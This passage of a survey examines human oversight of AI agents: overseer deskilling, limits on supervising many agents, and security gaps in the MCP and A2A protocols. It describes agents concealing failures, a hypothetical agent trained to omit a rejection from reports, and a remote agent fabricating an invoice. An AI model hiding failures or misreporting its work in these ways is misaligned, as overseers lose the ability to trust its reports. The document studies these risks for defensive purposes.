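In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that users have to get their own tasks done while guarding against harm. Agents produce more material than users can read, so users fall back on quick judgements, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent. Users also get less practice at the tasks they delegate, which leaves them less able to review the agent's work next time.

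The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues contains no new experiment. It is based partly on developer interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Passi co-wrote both papers, so the interviews are not independent evidence for the argument. Mitchell and colleagues report that the developers interviewed grew distant from the code they had to review, and then struggled to find and fix even simple faults.

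Their most distinctive claim is that careless oversight can affect the agent as well as the person. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how often users disapprove. A tired overseer approves quickly as long as the explanation reads well. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, and these make the next overseer less careful.

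Suppose the expenses agent can write two different reports about the hotel bill it split in two. Among busy users, 70 percent approve the report that mentions the original rejection, and 95 percent approve the one that omits it. A developer who rewards approval would be training the agent to hide the rejection, although nobody intended that.

Mitchell and colleagues rightly call this loop "potential". The mechanism is plausible, since they cite research in which users preferred models that flattered them, but they give no case in which approvals from tired overseers measurably changed an agent. They also worry that agents could learn which failures people rarely inspect. Agents did conceal failures in the experiments on upward deception, but those experiments did not test whether agents chose what to conceal by predicting what people would check.

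### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference is real, and it is their strongest point. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up, and that users already report losing focus. Those reports are weak evidence, since they include a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. The participants in the brain-activity study they cite were writing essays with AI, not supervising agents. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often, which may be a sign of adaptation, though an ambiguous one. Mitchell and colleagues show that adaptation isn't guaranteed,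 but they don't rule it out.

Another objection is that better explanations, traces and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a tired person still has to read the explanation, and that no interface can fix an employer's demand for speed. The experiments on traces and approval prompts support them, since people still missed many problems when using the most informative versions. However, their argument mainly applies to tools that inform people. An automated check that blocks a dangerous command doesn't need anyone's attention, and Anthropic's check stopped far more planted commands than its human testers did. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such checks only for properties that require no judgement. They don't settle how much of oversight that covers, which is the main point of disagreement.

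The broadest objection is that alignment, meaning training models to act as people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, while safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now. They also think perfect agents are unrealistic because different users want conflicting things. Their first point is sound, although requiring oversight doesn't show that it works.

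A narrower version of the objection relies on training models with human preferences. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this would reinforce whatever tired people approve, unless developers check approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality. That holds where developers train on such approvals. But Mitchell and colleagues also observe a shift towards training models on feedback from other AI systems, and treat it as another reason to doubt that human feedback can correct the models. The same shift would weaken the feedback loop they describe, because that loop depends on careless human approvals.

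### What happened to doctors' detection rates

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. One standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using AI to highlight possible growths, with the AI on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared the detection rate in examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

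The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop persisted after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

Nobody randomly assigned the doctors to AI exposure, so something else may have changed at the same time. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and that the workload may explain the drop. Budzyń and colleagues list this among their study's limitations and attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of a national screening programme, which freed appointments for other patients. They had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Rates also fell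 most at the centres where they had been highest, which could partly be regression to the mean.

The detection rate for examinations with AI in the second period adds to the doubt. It was 25.3 percent, also below the 28.4 percent that doctors had achieved earlier without AI, although this difference was not significant after adjustment. A loss of unaided skill doesn't readily explain why the aided examinations were no better than the earlier unaided ones. A heavier workload could affect examinations both with and without AI.

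*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examined how doctors perform after AI is removed. In Norway, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they were using it, and after it was removed. The study measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

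| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The inexperienced doctors did better while the AI was on, but the adjusted analysis found no lasting gain. However, the trial had no comparison group without AI, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The AI made no measurable difference to experienced doctors while it was on, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

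Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work on others. If so, the problem may be attention more than skill, because a doctor accustomed to AI help looks less carefully without it, then recovers. That would still matter to an overseer who uses agents every day. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning that does not include the Norwegian trial, calls the Polish result "an early signal", which seems about right.

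### Programmers and writers

The evidence on programmers and writers is mixed, and it mostly concerns a different risk, that people never acquire the skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers had to learn an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. Across other trials with 1,222 participants in total, AI help improved immediate performance but reduced later performance without it (d ≈ −0.42, a moderate effect).

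In a trial with 117 people writing essays, ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference to how much the writers learned. But Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised scores on a supervised test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations among 211 participants, and most of the gain remained a week later.

These studies agree more on how skill varied with the way people used the AI. Participants who asked for explanations tended to keep or gain skill, while those who asked for finished solutions or text tended not to. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more skilled or motivated. If the pattern is causal, overseers may be at risk of losing skill, because delegating a whole task to an agent means asking for a finished solution.

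Several smaller or less controlled studies fit this picture:

- *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a small preprint with 55 students, asked them to recall a line of code they had just submitted. Of those who worked without AI, 85 percent could do so accurately, compared with 48 percent of those who used it. On one of the tasks the group without AI also worked nearly twice as long, which may account for some of the difference.
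- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a preprint on logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.
- *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. A practice style that suggested AI use went with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who appeared on the rosters of two elite competitions. The study inferred AI use from activity records.
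- Most of the developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning with AI tends to be shallower. These are self-reports, and people often judge their own learning badly.

None of these studies measured whether people became worse at supervising an agent. Someone who forgets a line of code may still notice that an agent has deleted the wrong file. The evidence makes Mitchell and colleagues' claim about skill plausible, particularly for newcomers who delegate before they have learned the work. It doesn't establish that experienced overseers lose skill, or how quickly.

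### How many agents one person can run

Even a skilled and attentive overseer has limited time. Researchers who studied people controlling teams of robots estimated the limit with a quantity called *fan-out*:

fan-out = (time an agent can be left alone ÷ time each check takes) + 1

If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and each check takes 4 minutes, one person can check five other agents while the first is running, for a total of 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6 agents. The six checks exactly fill each agent's 24-minute cycle.

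The overseer has no spare time in that schedule, which suggests that six is an upper limit. They also need time to remember what each agent was doing. If that takes 2 minutes, each visit takes 6 minutes and the fan-out falls to 20 ÷ 6 + 1 ≈ 4.3. The table shows how much the result depends on the length of a check. The last two rows use times from experiments described earlier, with agents again working alone for 20 minutes.

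| Time per check | Fan-out |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 6 |
| 4 minutes, plus 2 to switch | 4.3 |
| 8 minutes 45 seconds (average for judging one finished answer with the specification display) | 3.3 |
| 16.3 seconds (median for an ordinary approval prompt) | about 75 |

The fan-out formula counts how many checks fit into the available time, regardless of their quality. In the last row, someone who glances at each request can supervise 75 agents by this formula, but people who took about that long approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

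Queues further reduce the number of agents one person can supervise. The formula assumes that agents finish in an orderly sequence, but real agents finish at irregular times. If working and checking times vary randomly around the same averages of 20 and 4 minutes, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about 5.7 minutes before the person gets to an agent. Only about four of the six agents are then working at any moment. With the 2-minute switching time, the average wait rises to nearly 13 minutes.

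Simultaneous failures are worse. If the company's finance system goes down, all six expenses agents may stop at once. At 4 minutes each, the last one waits 20 minutes, or 30 including the time spent switching between agents, and diagnosing an unfamiliar fault probably takes longer than a routine check. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time. If the agents stop safely, the only consequence is delay. If they carry on, the person may reach the last one too late to prevent damage.

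How long an agent can be left alone is also hard to estimate. Zhu and Cai warn against using the *time horizon*, a benchmark measure of the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Human working time indicates how complex a task is, not how long an agent can safely run unattended, and many uses require a success rate far above 50 percent. A model with an eight-hour time horizon may still need a check after ten minutes if its next action is a payment.

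*ParallelPilot* (2026) tested an interface for supervising parallel coding agents. Most of the 16 participants had little experience of working this way. With it, they used 3.25 agents at a time on average, about one more than with the ordinary interface, and 14 of them preferred the new one. They also guessed that they could comfortably supervise an average of 1.44 more agents in future.

Participants rated their control over the agents and the success of their interventions only slightly higher, and the differences weren't significant. One participant who preferred the ordinary interface said they ended up "not thinking as hard". The study shows that a better interface can get people to run more agents, but not that they supervise the additional ones well. The first Magentic-UI study can't settle that either, because it had people run three tasks at once without comparing this to running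 one at a time. Dhanorkar and colleagues call for studies of longer and more complex tasks than the small ones their interviewees mostly delegated.

### Protecting attention and skill

Mitchell and colleagues collect countermeasures from psychology, interface design and other fields. They do not test the measures themselves, but call for others to do so. Some of the measures are supported by considerably more evidence than others.

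Overseers can write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's, which prevents them from anchoring on its answer and leaves a record for later analysis. When people use AI advice, steps like this tend to reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. With agents, writing down a partial answer may be more practical than a full one. For example, an employee could write down the total they expect before opening the agent's report. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. A related approach has people reflect on their own thinking, and *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback of this kind reduced how much people offloaded to chat assistants.

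In **batch review**, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together. This reduces the time the reviewer spends switching between tasks. Five separate 2-minute checks, each with 2 minutes of reorientation, take 20 minutes, while one 10-minute review with 2 minutes of reorientation takes 12. The reviewer also sees related actions side by side, which could reveal that a hotel bill was split in two. Developers already review much of their agents' code this way, but that doesn't show how well it works. Batch review can't prevent actions that take effect before the review.

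**Planted errors.** An employer inserts known mistakes into an agent's output and records whether the overseer catches them. Anthropic measured attention to a coding agent this way by planting commands, but didn't test whether planting errors keeps people alert. Bainbridge rejected a similar suggestion, artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the computer. An employer may avoid this problem by revealing the planted errors afterwards, so that overseers learn the agent didn't make them.

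**Rotation** means moving people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. The Polish colonoscopy study gives a reason for caution, because the centres already alternated between days with and without AI, and detection fell on the days without it. Constant use might have been worse, but alternating evidently doesn't guarantee that people keep their skills.

**Breaks and shifts.** The half-hour limit on vigilance and the decline over a session of approvals are both reasons to give overseers breaks. But people in the vigilance experiments watched a display on which little happened, whereas someone overseeing several agents may be overloaded rather than bored. How often such an overseer should take a break is unknown.

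Overseers can practice doing the work without AI. Bainbridge proposed that operators of an industrial plant control it by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. Similarly, an employee whose agent files claims could file every tenth one personally. Bainbridge argued that people recall what they use, but this practice takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save. She also noted that a simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, so training should teach general problem-solving strategies.

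Of these six, only planted errors have had a large trial with an agent in the studies discussed here, and that trial used them to measure attention, not to improve it. Mitchell and colleagues point out a practical advantage of breaks, rotation and planted errors, which is that they don't depend on the overseer noticing their own judgement slipping.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring overseers' attention by tracking whether their reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, whether they disagree with the agent less over time, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate performance. Bainbridge mentions an earlier proposal, from 1981, to have computers monitor operators' eye movements.

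Such measures are also easy to misread and game. Reviews may get shorter because the overseer has learned the task, and disagreements may become rarer because the agent has improved. Employees can leave the review window open while doing something else if their manager tracks reviewing time, or refuse a few harmless actions if their manager tracks refusals. Planted errors are harder to game, but a small number of them gives only a rough estimate of one person's detection rate. If someone catches 6 out of 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 26 to 88 percent. An employer could reasonably pool the results across a team to decide how long sessions should be, but they would be a poor basis for ranking individuals.

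## Protocols between agents: identity, delegation and permission

An agent that a person has chosen to supervise may hand part of its work to another agent, perhaps one that a different company runs and the supervisor has never heard of. An *agent protocol* is a shared set of rules that agents use to find, address and instruct tools or other agents.

Suppose the photograph of the hotel bill is unreadable, so the expenses agent asks the hotel chain's agent for a copy of the invoice. A protocol for this exchange must let the hotel know who is asking and on whose behalf, since it shouldn't give a guest's bill to strangers. The hotel also needs to know what the guest has authorised, because permission to see one invoice doesn't include permission to cancel next month's booking. Finally, both agents need a common way to return the result and mark the job as finished.

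### Languages built on beliefs

Researchers worked on this problem long before language models. Two standard message languages, KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and FIPA-ACL, labelled each message with its purpose, such as "ask", "tell" or "reply". *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) explains that these languages defined each purpose in terms of the agents' beliefs and intentions. For example, an agent that sends a "tell" message is, by definition, trying to make the receiver believe something.

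The computer scientist Munindar Singh and others objected that nobody outside an agent can check its beliefs or intentions. An agent could therefore break the rules of the language and nobody could prove it, which is a serious weakness when different companies build the agents. Many later researchers preferred to define messages by what both sides can observe, especially commitments such as a promise by the hotel's agent to send the invoice by Friday. On Saturday, everyone can see whether the hotel has met that commitment.

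### MCP and A2A

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Connecting 10 AI applications to 20 tools could need 200 separate connectors (10 × 20) without a shared protocol, but only 30 (10 + 20) with one, because each application and each tool needs just one connector. The application the user works with, called the *host*, reaches each tool or data source through a small program called a *server*. The host runs a *client* for each server it connects to. The server lists and describes its tools, and the model decides which to use.

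Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 for communication between agents, often at different companies. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, now oversees both A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP as vertical, because the host controls the tools below it, and A2A as horizontal, because the other agent is an independent peer.

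Developers don't always follow this division. Predoaia and colleagues built the same team of agents twice, once with each protocol. One agent drafted a software design, two others checked it, and a fourth coordinated them. The MCP version was simpler, but the developers had to write their own code to track the conversation and the task's progress, which A2A does automatically. This was a single, narrow test, but the choice of protocol affects what an overseer can inspect. A2A gives every task a standard status, while custom code records only what its developers choose to record, if anything.

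Other protocols serve related purposes. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) describes the Agent Communication Protocol as a way to exchange text and other media over ordinary web requests. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) lets agents find each other across the open internet without a central directory, and each agent proves its identity with cryptographic keys. With Agora, agents negotiate the format of their exchange in written documents that other agents can reuse.

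### One delegated task, message by message

The Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation, reduces A2A to four objects: the agent card, the message, the task and the artifact. In the hotel example, they would appear in this order under version 1.0 of the protocol:

1. The expenses agent fetches the hotel agent's *agent card*, a file at a standard address on the hotel's website. The card lists the agent's skills, where to send requests and how callers must identify themselves.
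2. The expenses agent identifies itself by the method on the card, for example with a secret key or a digital certificate.
3. It sends a *message* asking for the invoice for Tuesday night. A message can contain text, files, links or structured data.
4. The hotel agent could answer a simple question with another message. Because it has to search the hotel's records, it opens a *task* instead and returns an identification number and a status.
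5. The status changes from "submitted" to "working". The expenses agent can check it from time to time, keep a connection open for updates or have the hotel agent notify it.
6. The hotel agent finds two guests with the same surname. It sets the status to "input required" and asks for the booking number. The expenses agent supplies it and the task resumes.
7. The hotel agent sets the status to "completed" and returns the invoice as an *artifact*, the protocol's term for what a task produces. The task could also have ended as failed, cancelled or rejected.

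The employee doesn't appear in any of these steps. At step 6, the expenses agent might find the booking number in the employee's calendar or ask the employee for it. The employee would have reason to notice that another company's agent was involved only if the expenses agent asked.

A valid card can also name an agent without naming anyone responsible for it. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) counts 14 fields, of which 8 are required. Google Cloud's technical reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, marks the agent's name and description as required but not its provider, the organisation behind it.

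### What is required and what is only recommended

Internet specifications use capitalised words to show how binding a rule is. MUST is an absolute requirement, SHOULD is a recommendation that developers may set aside for good reason, and MAY is an option. The July 2026 Model Context Protocol (2026) specification says there SHOULD always be a person able to refuse a tool call. It doesn't prescribe how the application asks them, so a product that never asks can still comply. The table covers this and related rules.

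| Rule | Protocol | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A person can refuse a tool call | MCP | Recommended |
| A person can refuse a server's request to use the host's model | MCP | Recommended (draft text) |
| The application shows which tools the model can use | MCP | Recommended |
| A server checks what a client is authorised to do | MCP | Optional |
| The provider signs its agent card | A2A | Optional |
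| The client checks the signature if there is one | A2A | Recommended |
| An agent enforces the identity checks listed on its card | A2A | Required (2025 text) |
| An agent pauses the task when it needs further credentials | A2A | Recommended (2025 text) |

The draft rule comes from the Model Context Protocol documentation, and the two 2025 rules come from an early version of the A2A Protocol. IntuitionLabs' *MCP Server Permissions Architecture* (2026) confirms that MCP leaves authorisation optional, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports the status of the two signature rules.

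There are good reasons not to make every recommendation binding. Requiring that a person be able to refuse every tool call would make little sense for a program that reads the weather every hour. But without a binding rule, whether a product asks anyone for approval depends on its settings, and an overseer can't infer it from the words "supports MCP".

The July 2026 revision of MCP made it easier for tools to ask people for input. According to TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask*, a tool can now stop partway through a call and request a confirmation or a missing detail from a person. The client collects the answer and sends the original call again. TinyFish also cites May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which warns that MCP does not itself ensure that repeating a call is harmless. If a payment tool had already sent the money before it paused, the second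 call might send it again. Developers who use the new pause therefore need to ensure that each tool recognises a repeated request.

Approvals can also go out of date. Acharya and Gupta point out that an MCP server can change a tool's description or behaviour after the user has approved it. An employee who permanently allowed a tool called "read receipts" would then be allowing a tool with the same name but a different function.

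### The growth of tools that act

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) tracked 177,436 public MCP tools from 19,388 servers, published between November 2024 and February 2026, and used a language model to sort them into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file, sending an email or moving a drone. Human experts agreed with the model's classification in 81 percent of cases.

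Action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads over those 16 months, although Acharya and Gupta report these figures as shares of all tools. Only 36 percent of the published tools were action tools, so the increase reflects which tools people install.

Downloads are a rough measure of use because they record that someone installed a server, not that an agent called its tools. Stein had download data for only 3,854 servers and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Installing a server with nine tools that write and one that reads therefore adds nine action downloads and one perception download, even if the agent only reads. A few popular servers with many action tools could account for much of the rise. However, the trend was similar among servers from registered companies, where the share rose from 21 to 71 percent.

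The shift means that more mistakes take effect before an overseer sees them. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, so the figures do not mean that most agent activity is dangerous. Payments are an exception, and the number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

The kind of tool may matter more than the number of tools. General-purpose tools, which control a whole browser or computer, grew from 41 to 50 percent of downloads, and 94 percent of downloads of general-purpose servers were of servers that can act. A company can easily allow a tool that reads receipts and block one that sends money. A browser can do both, so a company that allows one knows little about what the agent will do with it, and somebody has to judge each use. Stein expects this to become arduous, and approval fatigue would make it worse. He suggests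 making permissions depend on the context in which an agent uses the tool, and having a person authenticate large transfers and other consequential actions.

An agent that uses a browser also bypasses most of the rules in this section. It can visit the hotel's website like any guest, without showing a card, and the hotel may not realise it is dealing with software.

### What the security analyses found missing

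In a September 2026 preprint, Lotfi and colleagues asked what A2A fails to guarantee even if everyone follows it perfectly. They used language models to turn the version 1.0 specification into 929 formal statements, then used these to build a model of the 37 states an exchange can be in and the 76 transitions between them. They searched this model for sequences that would violate one of the specification's security goals, assuming that all participants also used the optional protections.

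The search produced 17 candidates and the automated check accepted 16 of them. The researchers then reviewed these by hand, confirming 11, rejecting 4 and finding 1 duplicate. The table groups the 11 by the property they affect.

| Property | What the specification lacks |
|---|---|
| Authenticity: agents are what they claim to be | Proof of advertised skills; clear rules for trusting the keys that sign cards |
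| Confidentiality: only the right parties see the data | An owner for each conversation; an end to live updates when access ends; checks on the address that receives notifications |
| Integrity: tasks and results stay intact | A check on results that arrive in pieces; protection when two parties act on a task at once |
| Authority: permissions stay within what the user gave | The user's identity after several hand-offs; a limit on permissions that build up during a task |
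| Availability: work eventually finishes | A time limit on paused tasks; a way out when agents wait for each other in a circle |

The loss of identity matters most for oversight. If the employee's agent had gone through a travel agency's agent to reach the hotel's, the hotel's agent could identify only the travel agency as the requester, because A2A establishes identity separately for each connection. If the hotel's agent then needed an extra login, its request would pass back along the chain and reach the employee as if it came from their own agent. The employee couldn't tell who requested the login or how many agents it would pass through. In the experiments on approval prompts, people judged requests better when they saw more of the facts, but here the software that writes the prompt doesn't have those facts to show.

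Because there is no time limit, a task that pauses for a person can wait forever, and someone supervising several agents may not notice that one has stopped.

These gaps are in the written specification, and the study doesn't show that anyone has exploited them. Companies can also add their own protections. Lotfi and colleagues count it as a gap when the specification leaves a problem to developers without providing a mechanism, but a protocol designer might call that deliberate flexibility. That defence is more convincing for problems a company can solve alone. The hotel can decide for itself that each conversation on its server belongs to the client who started it. To learn who is behind the travel agency's request, though, it needs every agent in the chain to pass that information on in the same form.

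The researchers report a precision of 73.3 percent, meaning that 11 of 15 distinct candidates were real gaps, and an F1 score of 84.6 percent, which combines precision with the share of real gaps found. Together, these figures imply that the method found every real gap, but the only gaps anyone could count were among its own candidates, so the F1 score doesn't account for any it missed.

In February 2026, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues compared MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*. They identified twelve risks and used expert judgement to rate the likelihood and impact of each during setup, operation and updates. They also took measurements for one gap, which is that MCP does not require proof that a tool comes from the provider the agent expects. They counted how often an agent connected to several servers ran a tool from the wrong one.

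Agora's problem is more basic because its designers assumed that all agents cooperate and did not define what an attacker might do. ANP has a detailed identity design, but Anbiaee and colleagues found no rigorous tests of it against attackers. The two analyses point to similar weaknesses in MCP, where it can be unclear whose tool is answering, and in A2A, where it can be unclear whose request an agent is carrying out.

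### Agents that hide their workings by design

A2A assumes *opaque execution*. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes agents working together "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". One advantage is that the hotel doesn't have to reveal its booking system or its other guests' data. Another is that two companies can connect agents built in completely different ways.

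It also removes most of the evidence that an overseer would use. When a company runs its own agent, a reviewer can compare the final report with the log of tool calls. When the work crosses into another company, the log contains only the messages sent and received. The remote agent reports the status "completed" itself, so if it couldn't find the invoice and made one up, the expenses agent would still receive a finished task and a plausible document, much like the invented files in the upward deception experiments.

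A version of Singh's objection also applies to A2A. The protocol doesn't define messages by anyone's beliefs, and everyone can observe a task's status, but the status records only progress and not what one side owes the other. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that A2A leaves the legal relationship between the organisations outside the protocol. The hotel may well have a contract that makes it responsible for a false invoice, but nothing in the exchange identifies that contract.

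*We Have All the Cards* explains that an agent's signed card shows who published it and that nobody has altered it, but the description inside can still be false. Lotfi and colleagues propose that an independent party test the agent's skills and sign the result, with an expiry date. They accept that this wouldn't show how the agent behaves on a particular job.

Jing and Qi (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, describe a system that lets an outside auditor check an agent's work while its messages stay private. It uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An agent can prove how much computation it used, or that its output came from the given request. Jing and Qi report that verification stays below 4.14 percent of total communication costs. These proofs would help settle a dispute over a bill, but they would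 not reveal whether the agent chose a sensible method, which mattered in the analysis of fly movements.

### Identifiers, signed consent and limits that travel

Several proposals are designed to pass the user's identity and permission along with the task. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) combines existing techniques into one design. The agent's operator gives it a permanent identifier linked to cryptographic keys. A trusted issuer then signs a credential stating what the agent may do for one task, and this permission expires when the task ends. The agent shows the credential to the hotel's agent, which checks the signature and whether the credential is still valid.

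If the agent starts to misbehave, its operator can revoke everything at once through a shared registry, though this may not take effect immediately. By default, revocation stops the agent from renewing its certificate, and only later connections fail. Stopping it instantly requires every agent it contacts to check the registry each time. An overseer with a stop button would need to know which method the system uses. The design stores the registry on a blockchain, but Budzyn and colleagues acknowledge that the blockchain isn't the source of trust, so somebody still has to decide which issuers to believe.

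An agent's identifier shows who is making a request but doesn't prove that the user agreed to it. The user can provide that proof by signing the terms. For example, the employee's phone might sign a statement that this agent may obtain the invoice for Tuesday night, may spend nothing and must finish by Friday. Any change to the text invalidates the signature, so no agent that passes the statement on can widen the permission. The Agent Payments Protocol applies signed consent to purchases, where the shop and the bank both have reason to want proof.

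A signature proves that someone approved those exact words with the user's key, but not that they read the words, and approval fatigue is a problem here too. Signed consent could leave the user worse off in a dispute, because a careless click becomes lasting evidence of agreement.

The permission should also shrink, or at least never grow, as agents pass the task on. If *P*₀ is the set of things the user allowed and *P*ₖ is what the *k*-th agent in the chain may do, the rule is

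*P*ₖ ⊆ *P*ₖ₋₁

so that each agent's permissions are a subset of the previous one's. The travel agency's agent could pass on the right to fetch one invoice, but not a right to change bookings that it never had.

A spending limit also has to apply to the combined spending of all the agents that share it. Suppose the employee authorises 200 dollars, and the orchestrator gives two subagents a copy of that limit. Each can spend 200 dollars within its own limit, so together they can spend 400. To prevent this, the orchestrator has to divide the budget, say into 120 and 80 dollars, or a shared record has to track what the agents have already spent.

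Lotfi and colleagues propose a similar token for A2A, which would name the original user and every agent in the chain. A request for a login would have to include the token, so the employee could see where the request came from. The resulting login would work only for its intended recipient. They tested this idea and two other fixes in mathematical models of the protocol. For each fix, the software checking the models found a violation of the security rule only when the fix was missing. This supports the logic of the proposals, but products still have to implement them correctly.

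These measures can limit damage and make it possible to find out afterwards who allowed what, but none of them checks whether an action is wise.

### What standards bodies have published

Many of the parts already exist as general internet standards. The token that Lotfi and colleagues propose could use OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a 2020 standard for passing permission between services, and a 2023 standard that ties a credential to one holder's key. The decentralised identifiers in ANP and in the design by Budzyn and colleagues are a World Wide Web Consortium standard. However, A2A 1.0 does not yet combine these standards into a record that follows a task from agent to agent.

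The specifications written for agents come from industry projects under the Linux Foundation, and companies adopt them voluntarily. Government bodies have published guidance, such as the NSA's on MCP, and classifications, such as the taxonomy of agent tools from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Stein used the taxonomy to separate tools that read from tools that act. Such a taxonomy gives regulators a common way to count and compare tools, but it doesn't set rules for how an agent proves its authority.

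The A2A specification may soon change. Lotfi and colleagues told its maintainers that it lacks conversation ownership and that identity is lost between agents, and they are working with the project's steering committee on both problems.

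## What agents say to each other, and whether people can follow it

Agent protocols fix the form of a message but mostly leave its content to the agents, which usually write to each other in ordinary language. Language models already read and write text, so two agents can work together even if they run on different models and neither reveals its inner workings. Liu (2026) points out in *Beyond tokens*, a survey of communication between agents, that people can also use readable messages as an audit log and a debugging aid. For example, an employee whose hotel claim failed can look up what the orchestrator told the subagent that filed it.

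### How a readable message can mislead

Suppose the employee tells the expenses agent to file everything from the trip, but to hold the Tuesday dinner until they know which project it belongs to. The orchestrator tells a filing subagent to file all receipts except the Tuesday dinner. The finance system won't close the trip while a receipt is outstanding, so the filing subagent tells a second subagent, which manages trip records, that the user has excluded the dinner, and asks it to mark the receipt as personal. The trip closes, and the employee can no longer claim the dinner.

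The first handover left out the word "until" and the reason for waiting. At the second, the filing subagent treated the orchestrator's shortened instruction as the employee's wish and added a decision that nobody had made. Neither message looks wrong on its own, so a reviewer would have to compare the last message with the employee's original request. The records subagent couldn't do this because it never received the request. Including the employee's exact words in each handover would make the change easier to catch, but it would also make the messages longer.

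Agents can also repeat an error as fact. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents estimating a probability. The later agents settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, agents criticised one another's views, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. So adding more agents to check the work doesn't guarantee an independent check.

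The person who receives the final output may see none of the exchanges between the agents that produced it. Mitchell and colleagues note that when agents plan, carry out and evaluate a task, their exchanges can obscure critical information before anyone sees an output. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) proposes checks at the handovers between agents. It also argues for checking the whole system, because agents that each work as designed can still cause a failure together.

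### Why teams of agents fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces from seven open-source systems in which several agents work together. The agents wrote software, solved mathematics problems and did general assistant tasks, mostly using GPT-4-series models or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The systems failed at between 41 and 86.7 percent of their tasks.

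Six experts first studied about 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The researchers used these traces to define 14 kinds of failure in three categories. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection. The table shows the sum of the published shares for each category.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44% | Repeating a step; not recognising that the task is finished; ignoring a requirement |
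| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning; drifting off the task; guessing instead of asking |
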